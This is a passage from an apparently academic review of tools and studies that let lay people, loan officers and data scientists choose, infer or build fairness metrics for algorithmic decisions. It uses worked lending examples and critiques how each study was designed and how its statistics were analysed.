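For the final question, FairnessLab plots possible cut-offs by their fairness and by the decision-maker's gain, and marks those where improving one would worsen the other. In the 2022 loan example, most of the marked options would lose the bank money. Hertweck and colleagues offer no principle for choosing among the rest and leave that choice to the people involved.

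### Testing guided questions on 109 students

The publications on these tools report no tests with non-experts. Ruf and Detyniecki only describe the Fairness Compass and work through examples, and Liu and colleagues rely on their invented expert. FairnessLab's designers present it as a tool for data scientists and developers, and they demonstrated it by auditing COMPAS themselves. However, one experiment tested part of the framework behind FairnessLab.

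Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald ran this experiment at the University of Zurich in March 2024 and published it online in November 2025 as *Utility on the Brain* (2026). The 109 participants had an average age of 23, and all had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Kandul and colleagues draw conclusions about lay people, but these participants were probably better prepared to compare ratios than most decision subjects.

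Participants judged a fictional employment agency that offers coaching to job seekers if a model predicts they will find work afterwards. They saw tables of the model's right and wrong predictions for Black and white job seekers, rated the fairness of the decisions from 1 to 7 and answered questions about the two types of error. They then chose a metric, calculated it for both groups and rated the decisions again.

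The 54 people in the unguided condition chose from a list of four metrics. The 55 in the guided condition first decided who benefits: everyone who receives coaching, only those who receive it and find work, or everyone whose prospects the model predicts correctly. They then decided whether all job seekers deserve the same average benefit or only those who would find work do, since coaching the others might waste money. Each pair of answers led to one of the same four metrics.

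| Metric | Answers that led to it | Unguided choices | Guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Correct predictions are the benefit; all deserve it equally | 19 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | Coaching benefits everyone who receives it; all deserve it equally | 14 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | Any view of the benefit; only those who would find work count | 17 | 31 |
| Equal share of successes | Coaching benefits only those who find work; all deserve it equally | 4 | 10 |

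The last metric compares the share of all members in each group who receive coaching and find work. Kandul and colleagues derived it from their framework, consider it the best match for comparing average benefits, and stress that guidance made it more popular. They report a z-score of 3.28 for the increase, which would be strong evidence, but the counts give a z-score of only about 1.7, so the increase could be due to chance.

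The shift across all four metrics is too large to attribute to chance, but the design of the questions could have produced it. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to equal opportunity, so people answering at random would arrive there half the time. In the experiment, 56% did. Kandul and colleagues tested the guided choices as a whole and found them compatible with random answers (p = 0.64). The choices would also be compatible with strong but evenly divided opinions.

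Kandul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that guidance helps lay people make "more informed decisions", meaning that participants had considered benefits and deservedness before choosing. They did not measure whether guided participants understood their metric better or chose one that fitted their aims better. The questions about errors came before the guidance, and participants in both conditions had to calculate their metric correctly before they could continue. Kandul and colleagues also note that the tables of benefits added no relevant information to the scenario. Their claim therefore rests on guided participants choosing differently, which they might also have done after misleading questions.

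Guidance made no significant difference to the final fairness ratings, but the chosen metric did. People who compared accuracy, which was 77% for white and 72% for Black job seekers, gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who compared successes, at 69% and 46%, gave an average of 2.5. Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gap, not the metric itself, but each metric had only one gap, so the data can't clearly separate the two. The researchers also warn that a framework which "funnels" people towards certain metrics will indirectly affect how fair those people think a system is, and that someone could exploit this.

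### Who decides where the answers lead

The best argument for guided questions is that every metric contains moral assumptions. As Baumann and colleagues point out, a bank that adopts equal opportunity assumes that what happens to defaulters doesn't matter for fairness. Someone who picks the metric from a menu may never notice this assumption, whereas FairnessLab's users have to decide whether to make it. Most people are also more used to arguing about who deserves a loan than about conditional probabilities.

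The designer still decides which metric each answer leads to, which is also a moral decision. FairnessLab's designers have changed their minds about it. Suppose a user believes that everyone should have enough, and sets the minimum benefit at 2 points. Under the 2022 framework, each group's average must reach the minimum, so the lender passes with averages of 4.08 and 2.22. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that a fairness metric should instead compare how many members of each group have enough. Under this rule the lender fails, even though the user's opinion is the same, because 48% of group A and only 32% of group B get more than 2 points. Kandul and colleagues left patterns of justice out of their experiment and noted this revision.

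The Fairness Compass has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that a user could reasonably follow it to demographic parity for COMPAS, although they think that metric might perpetuate bias in that case. They warn users not to assume that the tree always gives the correct answer. Ruf and Detyniecki don't claim that it does, but their plan to justify metrics to the public assumes a decision tree that people generally accept, and none exists yet.

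Buijsman would base the choice of metric on John Rawls's theory of justice, by concentrating on the most vulnerable groups and the metric that affects them most. This would give users a reason for each step, but only users who accept Rawls's theory would find those reasons good.

A more modest remedy is to show users which metrics their answers have ruled out. In the Zurich experiment, guided participants saw the formulas for the two metrics that remained after their first answer, but not for the two it had eliminated.

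## Inferring a metric from the choices people make

Guided questions end with a metric that the user can read. Other tools never show users a metric, but either infer one from their comparisons of algorithms or change the model in response to decisions that users mark as unfair.

### Comparing algorithms

In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, an early study led from the University of Oxford, Webb, Davoust and colleagues tested whether lay people could compare algorithms. They presented five algorithms for dividing 48 places on ten courses among 48 students. One gave the students with the best grades first pick, one maximised total satisfaction, and one made the least satisfied student as satisfied as possible. The other two combined satisfaction with grades. Participants read how each algorithm worked and saw charts of the results.

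In the 106 responses, 77% of choices went to the two algorithms that protected the least satisfied student. When the courses became medical specialisms, which would shape a whole career, participants shifted towards rewarding good grades. Webb and colleagues found fewer than five comments that suggested a misunderstanding, and concluded that lay people can make such choices in an informed way. But they judged understanding from participants' comments rather than a test, and only about a fifth of participants had a non-technical background.

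Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred participants' fairness metrics from their choices, without showing them the metrics. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people, with each person's race, gender, actual outcome and two algorithms' predictions. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and typed a reason.

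The software considered four candidates: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal opportunity (as equal false negative rates) and the outcome test (as equal shares of wrong positive predictions). Each started with a probability of 25%, and every answer changed the odds. Suppose that someone who cares about demographic parity would pick the first algorithm 80% of the time, while the other three metrics each predict a coin toss. If the participant picks it, the probability of demographic parity rises to

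0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 35%

After six such answers it reaches 85%, and the researchers counted anything above 80% as a match. The software chose each new question from 9,262 possibilities to best separate the remaining candidates. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough, whereas random questions took at least 600. No participant answered more than 20 questions.

Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants' choices matched none of the metrics. The researchers had predicted that people would want equal error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine.

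People may have favoured demographic parity because differences in predictions were the easiest inequality to see. Ten people divided by race and gender make groups of two or three, so an error rate within a group can depend on a single person. Counting predictions is simpler, and one participant explained a choice with the words "It expected only black females to reoffend." Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation with a version that calculated the gaps and listed them in a menu. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but 9 of 20 in the cancer one. They describe the result as robust, but the 45% in the cancer scenario is not a majority and is well below 73%.

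In a further run, the researchers removed demographic parity from the list of metrics, added two others and tested 50 people with the menu version. In the crime scenario, half matched no listed metric, which the researchers take as support for their main finding. The other half matched equal false positive or false negative rates. But 17 of 20 people had matched demographic parity when it was listed, so without it the software probably attributed a second-best metric to many of the 50 with high confidence. Its probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed metrics, however poorly they fit.

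Keeping accuracy equal also left out differences in accuracy, which matter to people. In a separate survey, participants chose between, for example, an algorithm that was right for 89% of women and 99% of men and one that was right for 86% of both groups. They put more weight on accuracy and less on equality when mistakes could lead to deaths or years in prison.

### Narrowing down a weight

Metric elicitation estimates how heavily a person weighs each kind of error rather than picking a metric from a short list, so it can represent opinions that fall between the standard metrics.

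A simplified version shows the idea. A lender makes two kinds of mistake. It refuses a share M of the people who would repay, and it approves a share D of the people who would default. Assume that the user wants the model with the lowest

cost = cos θ × M + sin θ × D

where θ is an unknown angle between 0 and 90 degrees. At 0 degrees only wrongful refusals matter, at 90 degrees only bad loans do, and at 45 degrees both count equally. The software has to find θ by asking which of two models is better.

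| | First model | Second model | What the user's choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | M = 10%, D = 30% | M = 20%, D = 20% | Prefers the first, so θ is below 45° |
| Question 2 | M = 10%, D = 32% | M = 15%, D = 20% | Prefers the second, so θ is above about 22.5° |

Someone in the middle of the remaining range would find the two options in each pair equally good, so each answer halves the range. Five answers leave a range of 90/2⁵, or 2.8 degrees. For a user whose true angle is 30 degrees, the final range would run from 28.1 to 30.9 degrees. This means that a percentage point of bad loans matters 53–60% as much to the user as a point of wrongful refusals, although they never had to state that weight themselves.

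The method that Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, published also covers gaps between groups. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it looks for the weights in

cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁M + a₂D) + λ × (b₁ × gap in M + b₂ × gap in D)

The a's weight the overall errors, the b's weight the gaps between groups, and λ sets how much fairness matters compared with accuracy. If b₂ is zero, the fairness part is equal opportunity. If neither b is zero, it is a weighted form of equalized odds.

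The method finds these weights in three stages. It first offers only pairs of models that treat both groups alike, so that the gaps disappear and the answers depend only on the a's. It then finds the b's by assigning one group a model that approves everybody or nobody, which determines in advance which group has the higher rate. Finally, it searches for λ. A user might find the second stage bizarre, since no bank would propose a model that approves everybody in one group.

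The published method also uses four questions each time it halves the range, because it compares neighbouring points to find where the user's satisfaction peaks. At the precision the researchers used in their simulations, their formulas give about 550 questions for two groups and yes-or-no decisions. The number would be far lower for a rougher estimate and higher for more groups.

#### What it assumes about the answers

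Hiranandani and colleagues assume that users answer correctly unless two models score almost the same on the user's hidden metric. Mistakes between nearly equal models do little damage, but a mistake on an easy question does much more, at least in the simplified version. If the user at 30 degrees gives the wrong first answer, the search moves to the range above 45 degrees and never returns. After four more answers, all correct, it settles between 45 and 48 degrees, which wrongly implies that the user considers both errors about equally bad.

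People sometimes give inconsistent answers. In the kidney experiment, they did so on 10–18% of the controversial choices. If the rate were the same here, the chance of answering all five questions consistently would be between 37% and 59%. The comparison is rough, since some of the inconsistent answers would come late in the search and hardly affect the result.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. For each combination of two to five groups and two to five possible outcomes, they generated 100 random metrics, had the software question simulated users who answered according to those metrics, and recovered weights close to the originals. Because these users followed the formula by construction, the simulations show that the search works but don't test whether people's ideas of fairness fit the formula.

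#### Ten people and a cancer test

Two years later, *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) described the first trial with real people. Over video call, ten participants, all in their twenties with university degrees, compared systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Flow charts and bar charts showed how many patients out of 100 each system would diagnose correctly or wrongly. The software searched for one weight, the importance of detecting cancers compared with clearing healthy patients.

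It then tested the inferred metric on 15 random pairs, without telling participants that the search had ended. The metric predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten participants. This is a better check than most studies of fairness tools include, but Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline to compare it with. Every inferred metric gave more weight to finding cancers, from about twice to 31 times as much, so a crude rule such as "choose the system that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same answers.

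The best argument for the method comes from the interviews afterwards. All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems.

The trial had no groups, so it had no fairness metric. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), which extends the mathematics to more complicated metrics, also reports a study of ten people, but it estimated only the relative weight of the two kinds of correct diagnosis. All three publications use only simulated users for the stages that weigh gaps between groups.

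### The Wharton threshold tool

Hsiao and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, have designed a tool in which people set risk thresholds, the cut-offs at which a predicted risk becomes a refusal. These are different from fairness thresholds. The tool reduces a complicated decision to moving a cut-off, and shows how competing fairness metrics change in response. Users can see the metrics, but they express their preference by setting the cut-off instead of choosing a formula.

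The loan example shows what a user might see if such a tool allowed a separate cut-off for each group. Relaxing group B's cut-off to approve ten more applicants, eight of whom default, would close the gap in approval rates. But the gap in predictive equality would grow from zero to 13 points, because the lender would then approve 26 of the 60 future defaulters in group B. The gap in equal opportunity would also grow, to 5 points. The user would have to decide whether closing the first gap justified widening the other two.

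The researchers plan to study settings where improving one metric would worsen another, and to find out which of these settings people consider fair. They also want to know whether the design of the exercise changes what people see as fair. No results are available yet. Wharton's Mack Institute lists the project as a funded research proposal, and the abstract doesn't describe a sample.

### Correcting decisions instead of choosing a metric

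Some tools ask users to correct the model instead of choosing a metric. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) worked with 12 past loan applicants in the United States, Britain and Japan to design one for loan decisions. Users can look through applications, compare similar ones and mark decisions as fair or unfair. They can also drag bars to change how much each feature, such as income or nationality, counts in a decision.

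Nakao and colleagues tested the tool online with 388 people, about half of whom reported some familiarity with AI, machine learning or statistics. The model was unfair to foreigners by the four-fifths rule, because their approval rate was 0.718 of the citizens' rate. Participants had 20 minutes with 300 applications, and 230 of them suggested new weights. When the researchers pooled these suggestions afterwards, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the legal benchmark of 0.8.

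Individually, 115 people's changes raised the ratio and another 115 people's changes lowered it. The pooled figure improved because the gains were larger than the losses. Participants probably did not intend these gains. Those who raised the ratio did not differ significantly from those who lowered it in the weight they gave nationality, but the two groups did differ on features such as credit risk and type of loan. Participants never saw the effect of their changes, so they could not have corrected them.

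*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of such feedback in more detail, with a larger dataset and a more complex model. In the first study, 58 lay users marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change the weights, again without seeing the consequences. The researchers reversed the outcome of each application a user had marked unfair, added the corrected application to the training data and retrained the model.

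Pooling everyone's feedback slightly improved some metrics. For example, the ratio of approval rates between the worst- and best-treated age groups rose from 0.46 to 0.47, still far below 0.8. Separate models for each participant gave mixed results, and about a quarter of these models made the ratio for gender worse.

The second study let 66 people watch two fairness metrics change as the model learned from their feedback, and undo their last step if they disliked the result. When the researchers pooled everyone's unfair labels, the ratio for marital status improved from 0.71 to 0.75, but the ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.63. When they also used the participants' weights, the age ratio fell to 0.53. The two studies used different training data and the second model was fairer to begin with, so these results don't prove that seeing the metrics was useless. Participants reported high mental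 effort on NASA-TLX, and many complained about confusing screens, too much information or too little time.

A simpler reason the metrics did not improve may be that they weren't the ones people wanted. Before starting, 31 of the 66 people chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, a view Taka and colleagues link to counterfactual fairness. The screen instead showed the ratio of approval rates and a measure of error gaps.

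Taka and colleagues suggest that feedback like this could help choose a metric by showing which one improves most consistently. That inference is weak, because a metric can improve for reasons users never considered. Suppose a model approves 20% of one group and 40% of another, and users object to refusals in both groups until the rates are 30% and 50%. The ratio between the rates rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the gap is still 20 points and the users may not have thought about groups.

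Corrections let people express things that a menu of outcome metrics leaves out. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other feature, and on average they cut it by 63%. This resembles the complaints about telephones in the credit study by Luo and colleagues, except that here users could act on the complaint directly. But the same freedom makes the feedback hard to interpret, because an "unfair" label may mean that the lender discriminated, used an irrelevant feature or got the answer wrong.

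### Less mathematics, less control

The indirect methods require less of people and are much easier to run on a large scale. Srivastava et al. and Nakao et al. each tested hundreds of people online, without a researcher present.

Users lose the chance to see the metric and say it isn't what they meant. Testing the metric on further choices, as Ali and colleagues did, catches some errors. But it can't catch the error if a person consistently misreads the charts, because the metric would predict their answers well and still misrepresent their values.

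The pairs shown to users also limit what the software can learn. If every pair has equal false positive rates, no answer can distinguish equal opportunity from equalized odds. Taka and colleagues doubt that people's answers to such scenarios can separate metrics that differ only subtly.

How researchers ask the question also matters. Demographic parity was the clear favourite when Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was "more discriminatory", but it divided people in the child welfare interviews and was nobody's first choice in the credit studies. The settings and participants also differed, so the wording can't explain all of the variation. Research on dividing goods provides clearer evidence. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), people judged their own share to be less fair when they could swap it for someone else's.

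Even a perfectly inferred metric would only describe what people think is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research treats human judgement as the "ground truth" for fairness, which implicitly assumes that people are good judges of it. Srivastava and colleagues present their work as descriptive, but they also make the moral claim that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness.

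An inferred weight may not carry over to another decision either. Hiranandani and colleagues say that a metric learned in one application can be used in others as long as the user believes the context and trade-offs are the same, but often they won't be. The survey in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to choose between a less biased system and one that better protected its training data from attackers trying to infer the data's general characteristics. In a prison scenario, 73% prioritized fairness, as did 67% in a job scenario, but 57% preferred privacy in a mortgage scenario.

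## Writing a formula: the metric builder for loan officers

Some people's idea of fairness doesn't match any listed metric, so a menu or a decision tree is of little use to them. *Towards Responsible AI*, by Nakao and colleagues, describes FairHIL, a prototype for data scientists and loan officers that lets users write their own formula.

### Workshops at an Italian bank

FairHIL comes from the same project as the tool for correcting loan decisions that 388 people tried online. *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's method, in which a few future users help shape a tool in workshops and a larger group then tries it out. For FairHIL, both groups worked at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that also supplied the data and employs two of the tool's designers.

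Six loan officers and six data scientists met online in separate groups, for two hours in September 2020 and two more in November. In the first workshop, each group discussed what makes a loan decision fair, then spent about an hour looking for unfairness in 1,000 real, anonymised applications. They could search however they liked, and a researcher had a charting tool ready to answer their questions.

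The data scientists mostly compared groups and expected the tool to offer many metrics. They were wary of comparing individuals, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" The loan officers also cared about groups, and one said that young people, foreigners and people with no credit history were at a disadvantage. But they kept returning to the individual applicant and to affordability, meaning whether the person's income and outgoings leave enough to repay the loan. One wanted car loans and healthcare loans to be treated the same: "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?"

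Their views on affordability also affected how they interpreted a gap between groups. One loan officer thought the higher rejection rate among foreign customers was "not so small". Another saw "nothing unusual" in the difference between citizens and foreigners, because citizens usually earn more. A metric that compared only people who could afford their loans would help test the second officer's explanation. That explanation would look right if the gap disappeared, while something other than affordability would have to explain any gap that remained.

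Two of the requirements that Nakao and colleagues drew from these discussions led to the metric builder. Participants wanted to calculate new features from existing ones, such as affordability from income and payments, and to add fairness metrics that the tool lacked. Nakao and colleagues met both requests with a single screen, even though a feature describes one applicant and a fairness metric compares how the system treats several.

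The loan officers contributed the idea of affordability but did not design that screen. In the second workshop, a researcher clicked through an early prototype while participants watched and commented. Stumpf and colleagues would have liked them to sketch designs themselves but found this very difficult to arrange online.

### The builder and the screens around it

Users first load the data and choose the target, which is the column the model learns to predict. Here the target is whether the bank accepted the application, not whether the customer repaid, so a metric such as equal opportunity would treat the bank's past decisions as correct. Users then mark the features they consider sensitive and reach the fairness metrics screen.

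Data scientists can choose from five metrics on this screen:

- the difference between two groups' approval rates, which is demographic parity
- the ratio of the same two rates
- the gap in equal opportunity
- the average of the gaps in equal opportunity and predictive equality
- the Theil index, an economists' measure of inequality that here compares individuals instead of two groups

Loan officers see only demographic parity, because Nakao and colleagues considered it relatively simple and the most widely used. This spares loan officers much explanation, but the metric doesn't fit well with what they had asked for. It doesn't take affordability into account, and nobody in either of the credit studies by Luo and colleagues put demographic parity first. A loan officer who cares about affordability therefore has to use the builder.

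The builder has a field for the metric's name, a list of the features in the data, and a work area. Beside each feature, a chart shows how the bank's decisions vary with it. The user picks features and combines them using basic mathematical operators, much as in a spreadsheet. The builder doesn't show what the formula produces for an actual applicant, so a user who swaps the numerator and denominator gets no indication of the mistake. Nakao and colleagues suggest adding example output and more complex functions.

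In a comparison of FairHIL with five earlier tools, including the What-If Tool and the Fairness Elicitation Interface, only FairHIL lets users add their own fairness metric. The What-If Tool does let them create new features.

After the set-up, users see a screen built around a causal graph. Each feature's box in the graph shows the acceptance rate for each value of the feature and a small bar for the feature's demographic parity gap. Users can also combine up to three features to get a card with the acceptance rate and number of applications for each subgroup. A table lists every application, and another view shows two applications side by side.

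### Turning affordability into a metric

Nakao and colleagues don't give a formula for affordability, but a simple one might be:

affordability = (monthly income − monthly outgoings) / monthly instalment

A customer with an income of €2,000, outgoings of €1,400 and an instalment of €300 scores (2,000 − 1,400)/300, or 2. Another earns €3,000 but already spends €2,700, so the same instalment gives a score of 1. If the loan officer decides that a score of at least 1.5 means a customer can afford the loan, only the first customer can afford it, even though the second earns more.

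The builder's operators are enough to write this formula, but the result is a feature rather than a fairness metric. It gives each customer a number that would be the same even if the bank had refused everyone a loan. Nakao and colleagues call it a custom attribute that could serve as an informal "metric".

To get a fairness metric, the loan officer has to add a comparison. Suppose that 50 women and 50 men can afford their loans, and that the bank approves 30 of the women and 40 of the men. The approval rates are 60% and 80%, a gap of 20 points:

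P(Ŷ = 1 | can afford, G = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | can afford, G = woman) = 80% − 60%

The loan officer has reinvented conditional statistical parity, a standard metric that most participants in the *EARN Fairness* study ranked in their top three. The new part is the choice of affordability as the legitimate feature, which a loan officer is well placed to make.

Basic operators can't do this last step, because it involves selecting the customers who can afford their loans, grouping them by gender and counting approvals. The subgroup cards could help if FairHIL lets users combine affordability with gender. One card would then show 60% and another 80%, and the user could subtract one from the other. Nakao and colleagues don't describe anyone doing this. Luo later offered users the parts of a criterion as ready-made modules.

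#### One idea, several metrics

Conditional statistical parity may not be what the loan officers meant. Nakao and colleagues report that the officers wanted to accept anyone who could afford the loan, regardless of sensitive features. This standard can be applied without dividing applicants into groups. In the example, the bank violates it 30 times, by refusing 20 women and 10 men who could afford their loans. If the bank refused 10 more men who could afford theirs, it would violate the standard 40 times.

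| Standard | 30 women and 40 men approved | 30 women and 30 men approved |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men who can afford the loan have the same chance (gap in approval rates) | 20 points | 0 points |
| Everyone who can afford the loan gets it (share refused) | 30% | 40% |

The new policy makes the bank perfectly fair by the first standard but less fair than before by the second, so a loan officer who thinks in terms of the second would not accept it as an improvement.

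Nakao and colleagues suggest another reading, that the loan officers were trying to define when two applicants are similar. This links the officers' idea to individual fairness. On this reading, two customers with an affordability score of 2 should get the same decision, whatever else differs between them. The score would also answer the data scientist's question about how anyone could judge similarity, at least for loans.

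#### When the feature hides the unfairness

Nakao and colleagues point out that someone must still define affordability fairly, but don't pursue the problem. It is serious because the instalment in the formula depends partly on the repayment term the bank offers. In the workshops, loan officers mentioned that older people might seem too risky for long repayment terms. Ignoring interest, a customer who borrows €12,000 would pay €250 a month over four years or €500 a month over two. If the customer has €500 a month to spare, they would score 2 on the longer loan and 1 on the shorter one.

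Suppose the bank gives older customers only the shorter term. Of 50 older applicants, 20 reach the cut-off of 1.5, compared with 40 of 50 younger ones. The bank approves everyone who reaches the cut-off and refuses everyone else. Among customers who can "afford" their loans, the approval rate is 100% in both age groups, so conditional statistical parity holds exactly. But the bank approved 40% of older applicants and 80% of younger ones, and its own rule about terms may have caused much of the difference.

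An experienced loan officer might spot this, and a data scientist who had never arranged a loan probably wouldn't. But experience can also make a rule look natural. Stumpf and colleagues acknowledge that their method may build users' biases into a tool and support only current ways of working. Loan applicants, who would feel the effects, took no part in designing or testing FairHIL, although some had helped design the project's earlier tool.

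### Trying FairHIL out

Eight loan officers and nine data scientists from the bank tested FairHIL in individual one-hour online sessions. Six of the loan officers knew nothing about fairness in AI, and the other two had only heard of it. A researcher took each participant through the prototype, asking them to think aloud and to say whether and how they would use each part.

Four loan officers and seven data scientists said they would use the builder to create metrics. The data scientists wanted to add metrics that FairHIL lacked, while the loan officers wanted to calculate affordability. Nakao and colleagues call the builder "very popular", but other parts of the tool were more popular.

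| Part of FairHIL | Loan officers who would use it (of 8) | Data scientists who would use it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Custom metric builder | 4 | 7 |
| Subgroup combinations | 7 | 9 |
| Comparison of two applications | 6 | 9 |

The differences may mean little with so few people, but nothing suggests that loan officers valued the builder more than the simpler ways of looking at the data. One loan officer combined age, citizenship and net monthly income, and remarked that the acceptance rate of 54.2% was lower than expected. This useful observation about the bank's decisions did not require a formula.

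All these figures record intentions. Nakao and colleagues' preprint doesn't report any completed formulas. The test also couldn't have shown how a formula would perform in daily work, because FairHIL was not a fully working system.

#### Targets and sensitive features

Nakao and colleagues consider their explanations mostly successful, but five of the eight loan officers struggled with the idea of a target and four with sensitive features. They often took both terms to mean any feature that mattered in the decision.

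Income matters a great deal in lending, so a loan officer might well mistakenly mark it as sensitive. Suppose the bank accepts 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners. FairHIL would highlight income and show a large demographic parity gap for it, as if the bank should accept both groups at the same rate. Most loan officers would presumably disagree, since they want people to get loans they can afford.

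Misunderstanding the target would be a more serious problem in the builder. Any fairness metric has to include the decision in some form, and FairHIL records the decision as the target. Someone who thinks income is a target could build a formula entirely from customers' circumstances and believe it measures how the bank treats them. The affordability formula above is an example, and the builder would not warn the person writing it that the comparison is missing.

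Participants in both groups, especially the data scientists, also wanted to know how the ready-made metrics worked and when to use them. One data scientist complained that the descriptions "won't allow me to understand well if I am being discriminatory". If data scientists can't tell from a description what a metric is for, loan officers are unlikely to find it easier to write one.

#### Why nobody measured success

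Participants rated how well FairHIL helped them assess fairness and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Loan officers rated the tool slightly higher than data scientists did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups reported fairly high mental demand and effort, and both felt they had performed well. Nakao and colleagues take this as a sign that the effort was worthwhile. But a participant who had confused sensitive features with important ones could have felt just as successful.

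Stumpf and colleagues mention that participants worked through ten tasks, at which they could succeed or fail. Nakao and colleagues decided not to measure success because fairness is "such a subjective notion". They are right that no answer key can settle whether a bank's decisions are fair, but researchers can check whether a formula calculates what its author intended.

A researcher could easily check an officer's formula for affordability by giving the officer twenty applications, asking which customers could afford their loans, and then running the formula on the same twenty. If the formula's results differed from the officer's answers on six of them, either the formula or the officer's first judgement would need to be re-examined.

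### Metrics from workshops without software

Other researchers have had people design metrics in conversation, without a formula builder. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) worked with people whose posts or profiles depend on recommender systems, the software that decides what an app's users see. Six made content for platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven used dating apps. They met online in four groups of three or four and worked in a shared document. Most were white women, which Smith and colleagues name as a limitation.

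Each group began with its members' experiences of unfair treatment. It then picked one platform that everybody knew, listed goals for it and condensed them into a definition of fairness. Participants designed metrics only after these steps. Smith and colleagues asked them to specify four things for each metric, which a loan officer could specify as follows.

| What participants had to specify | A possible answer about affordability |
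|---|---|
| The data to collect | Income, outgoings, instalment and decision for each application |
| The groups to compare | Women and men who can afford their loans |
| How to tell that the system is fair | The approval rates are less than 5 points apart |
| How to tell that it is still not fair enough | The gap is 5 points or more |

The four answers together define a fairness criterion. FairHIL's builder lets users enter only the first. A sheet of paper listing the other three questions would have prompted the loan officers to add the comparison, even if they had never heard of conditional statistical parity.

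Participants in the exercise described their metrics in words, and no software calculated them, so nobody could find out whether a threshold was unrealistic or two metrics conflicted. Smith and colleagues could only discuss what might happen if a platform adopted the metrics. They warn that people's preferences may conflict with one another or with the company's goals, and that measuring fairness doesn't ensure fair outcomes.

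Most of Smith and colleagues' participants were also unsure how the recommendations worked. For that reason, one dating app user found it hard to say whether the app's treatment was fair. Someone who suspects that an app hides their profile can propose counting how often it appears, but only the company has those counts. The loan officers were in a much better position because they had 1,000 applications in front of them and years of experience granting loans.

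Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, left writing the formulas to researchers. The team worked with Kiva, an American nonprofit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world with little access to credit. Kiva's software recommends loans to potential lenders, which affects which borrowers they notice. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. Some were engineers, and others dealt mainly with lenders, donors or the local organisations that support borrowers. They discussed how to make search results fair for a new lender and how to choose loans for personalised emails.

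The researchers then derived a set of metrics from the employees' goals for a dashboard that Kiva's staff could use to discuss changes to the software. They found that comparing outcomes between groups did not fully capture those goals, because the employees also cared about the process behind a recommendation and about whether Kiva treats and represents people appropriately. An example of the latter would be how the site tells a borrower's story, which a formula made from income and instalments could not measure.

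This division of labour avoids the errors a novice would make with operators and targets. It also means that somebody else decides what the employees' words mean, and Luo and colleagues raise the same objection to inferring people's metrics for them. Kiva's employees can at least dispute a dashboard figure with their colleagues at the next meeting, which loan applicants can rarely do.

### Leaving the formula to a language model

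Loan officers who tested FairHIL had to work with operators, because the study predates chatbots that can write a formula from a plain-language request. These chatbots could easily supply the selecting and counting that FairHIL's builder lacks, but a short request would not be enough to identify the metric the user has in mind. For example, "People who can afford the loan should be treated equally" fits both standards in the table of women and men, although the bank policy that is fairer by one standard is less fair by the other. The request also doesn't specify how to calculate affordability, where to set the cut-off or whom to compare.

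If the model fills these gaps without showing the user, the user gets a correct formula for something they may not have meant. They can read the formula, which they couldn't do with a metric that software infers from their choices, but someone who needed help writing it may not be able to check it. The model would make fewer of these decisions alone if it first went through Smith and colleagues' four questions with the user. It could then apply the formula to customers the loan officer remembers. If a reliable customer came out as unable to pay, the officer would know something was wrong without having to understand conditional probability.

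## Building criteria from parts: 18 people and 47 criteria

FairHIL's formula builder left users to work out that a fairness metric has to compare something. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo gave users ready-made parts of a criterion and a researcher to help put them together. The 18 participants produced 47 fairness criteria, 18 of which concerned how the model uses features. Most tools for non-experts don't let people assess this.

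The study again used the German Credit data and a logistic regression model that was right 76% of the time. The researchers recruited people without AI training or experience through a university's public notices and social media. Twelve had taken out a loan. Each participant met a researcher in person for about 95 minutes on average.

### Plain words first

The researcher began by showing participants some applicants and explaining how the model worked, how heavily it weighed each feature and which features the law protects. Participants then described in their own words what fairness meant to them. After that, the researcher showed them cards explaining the eight metrics from the loan example and told them to use the cards as inspiration, not to change their original ideas.

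This order leaves an independent record of each person's aim, which the studies that began with a menu lacked. Luo doesn't report how well all 47 finished criteria match those aims, but the published examples allow a few checks. In one good match, a healthcare worker who had not finished high school said that people with similar characteristics should get the same treatment, and then chose consistency.

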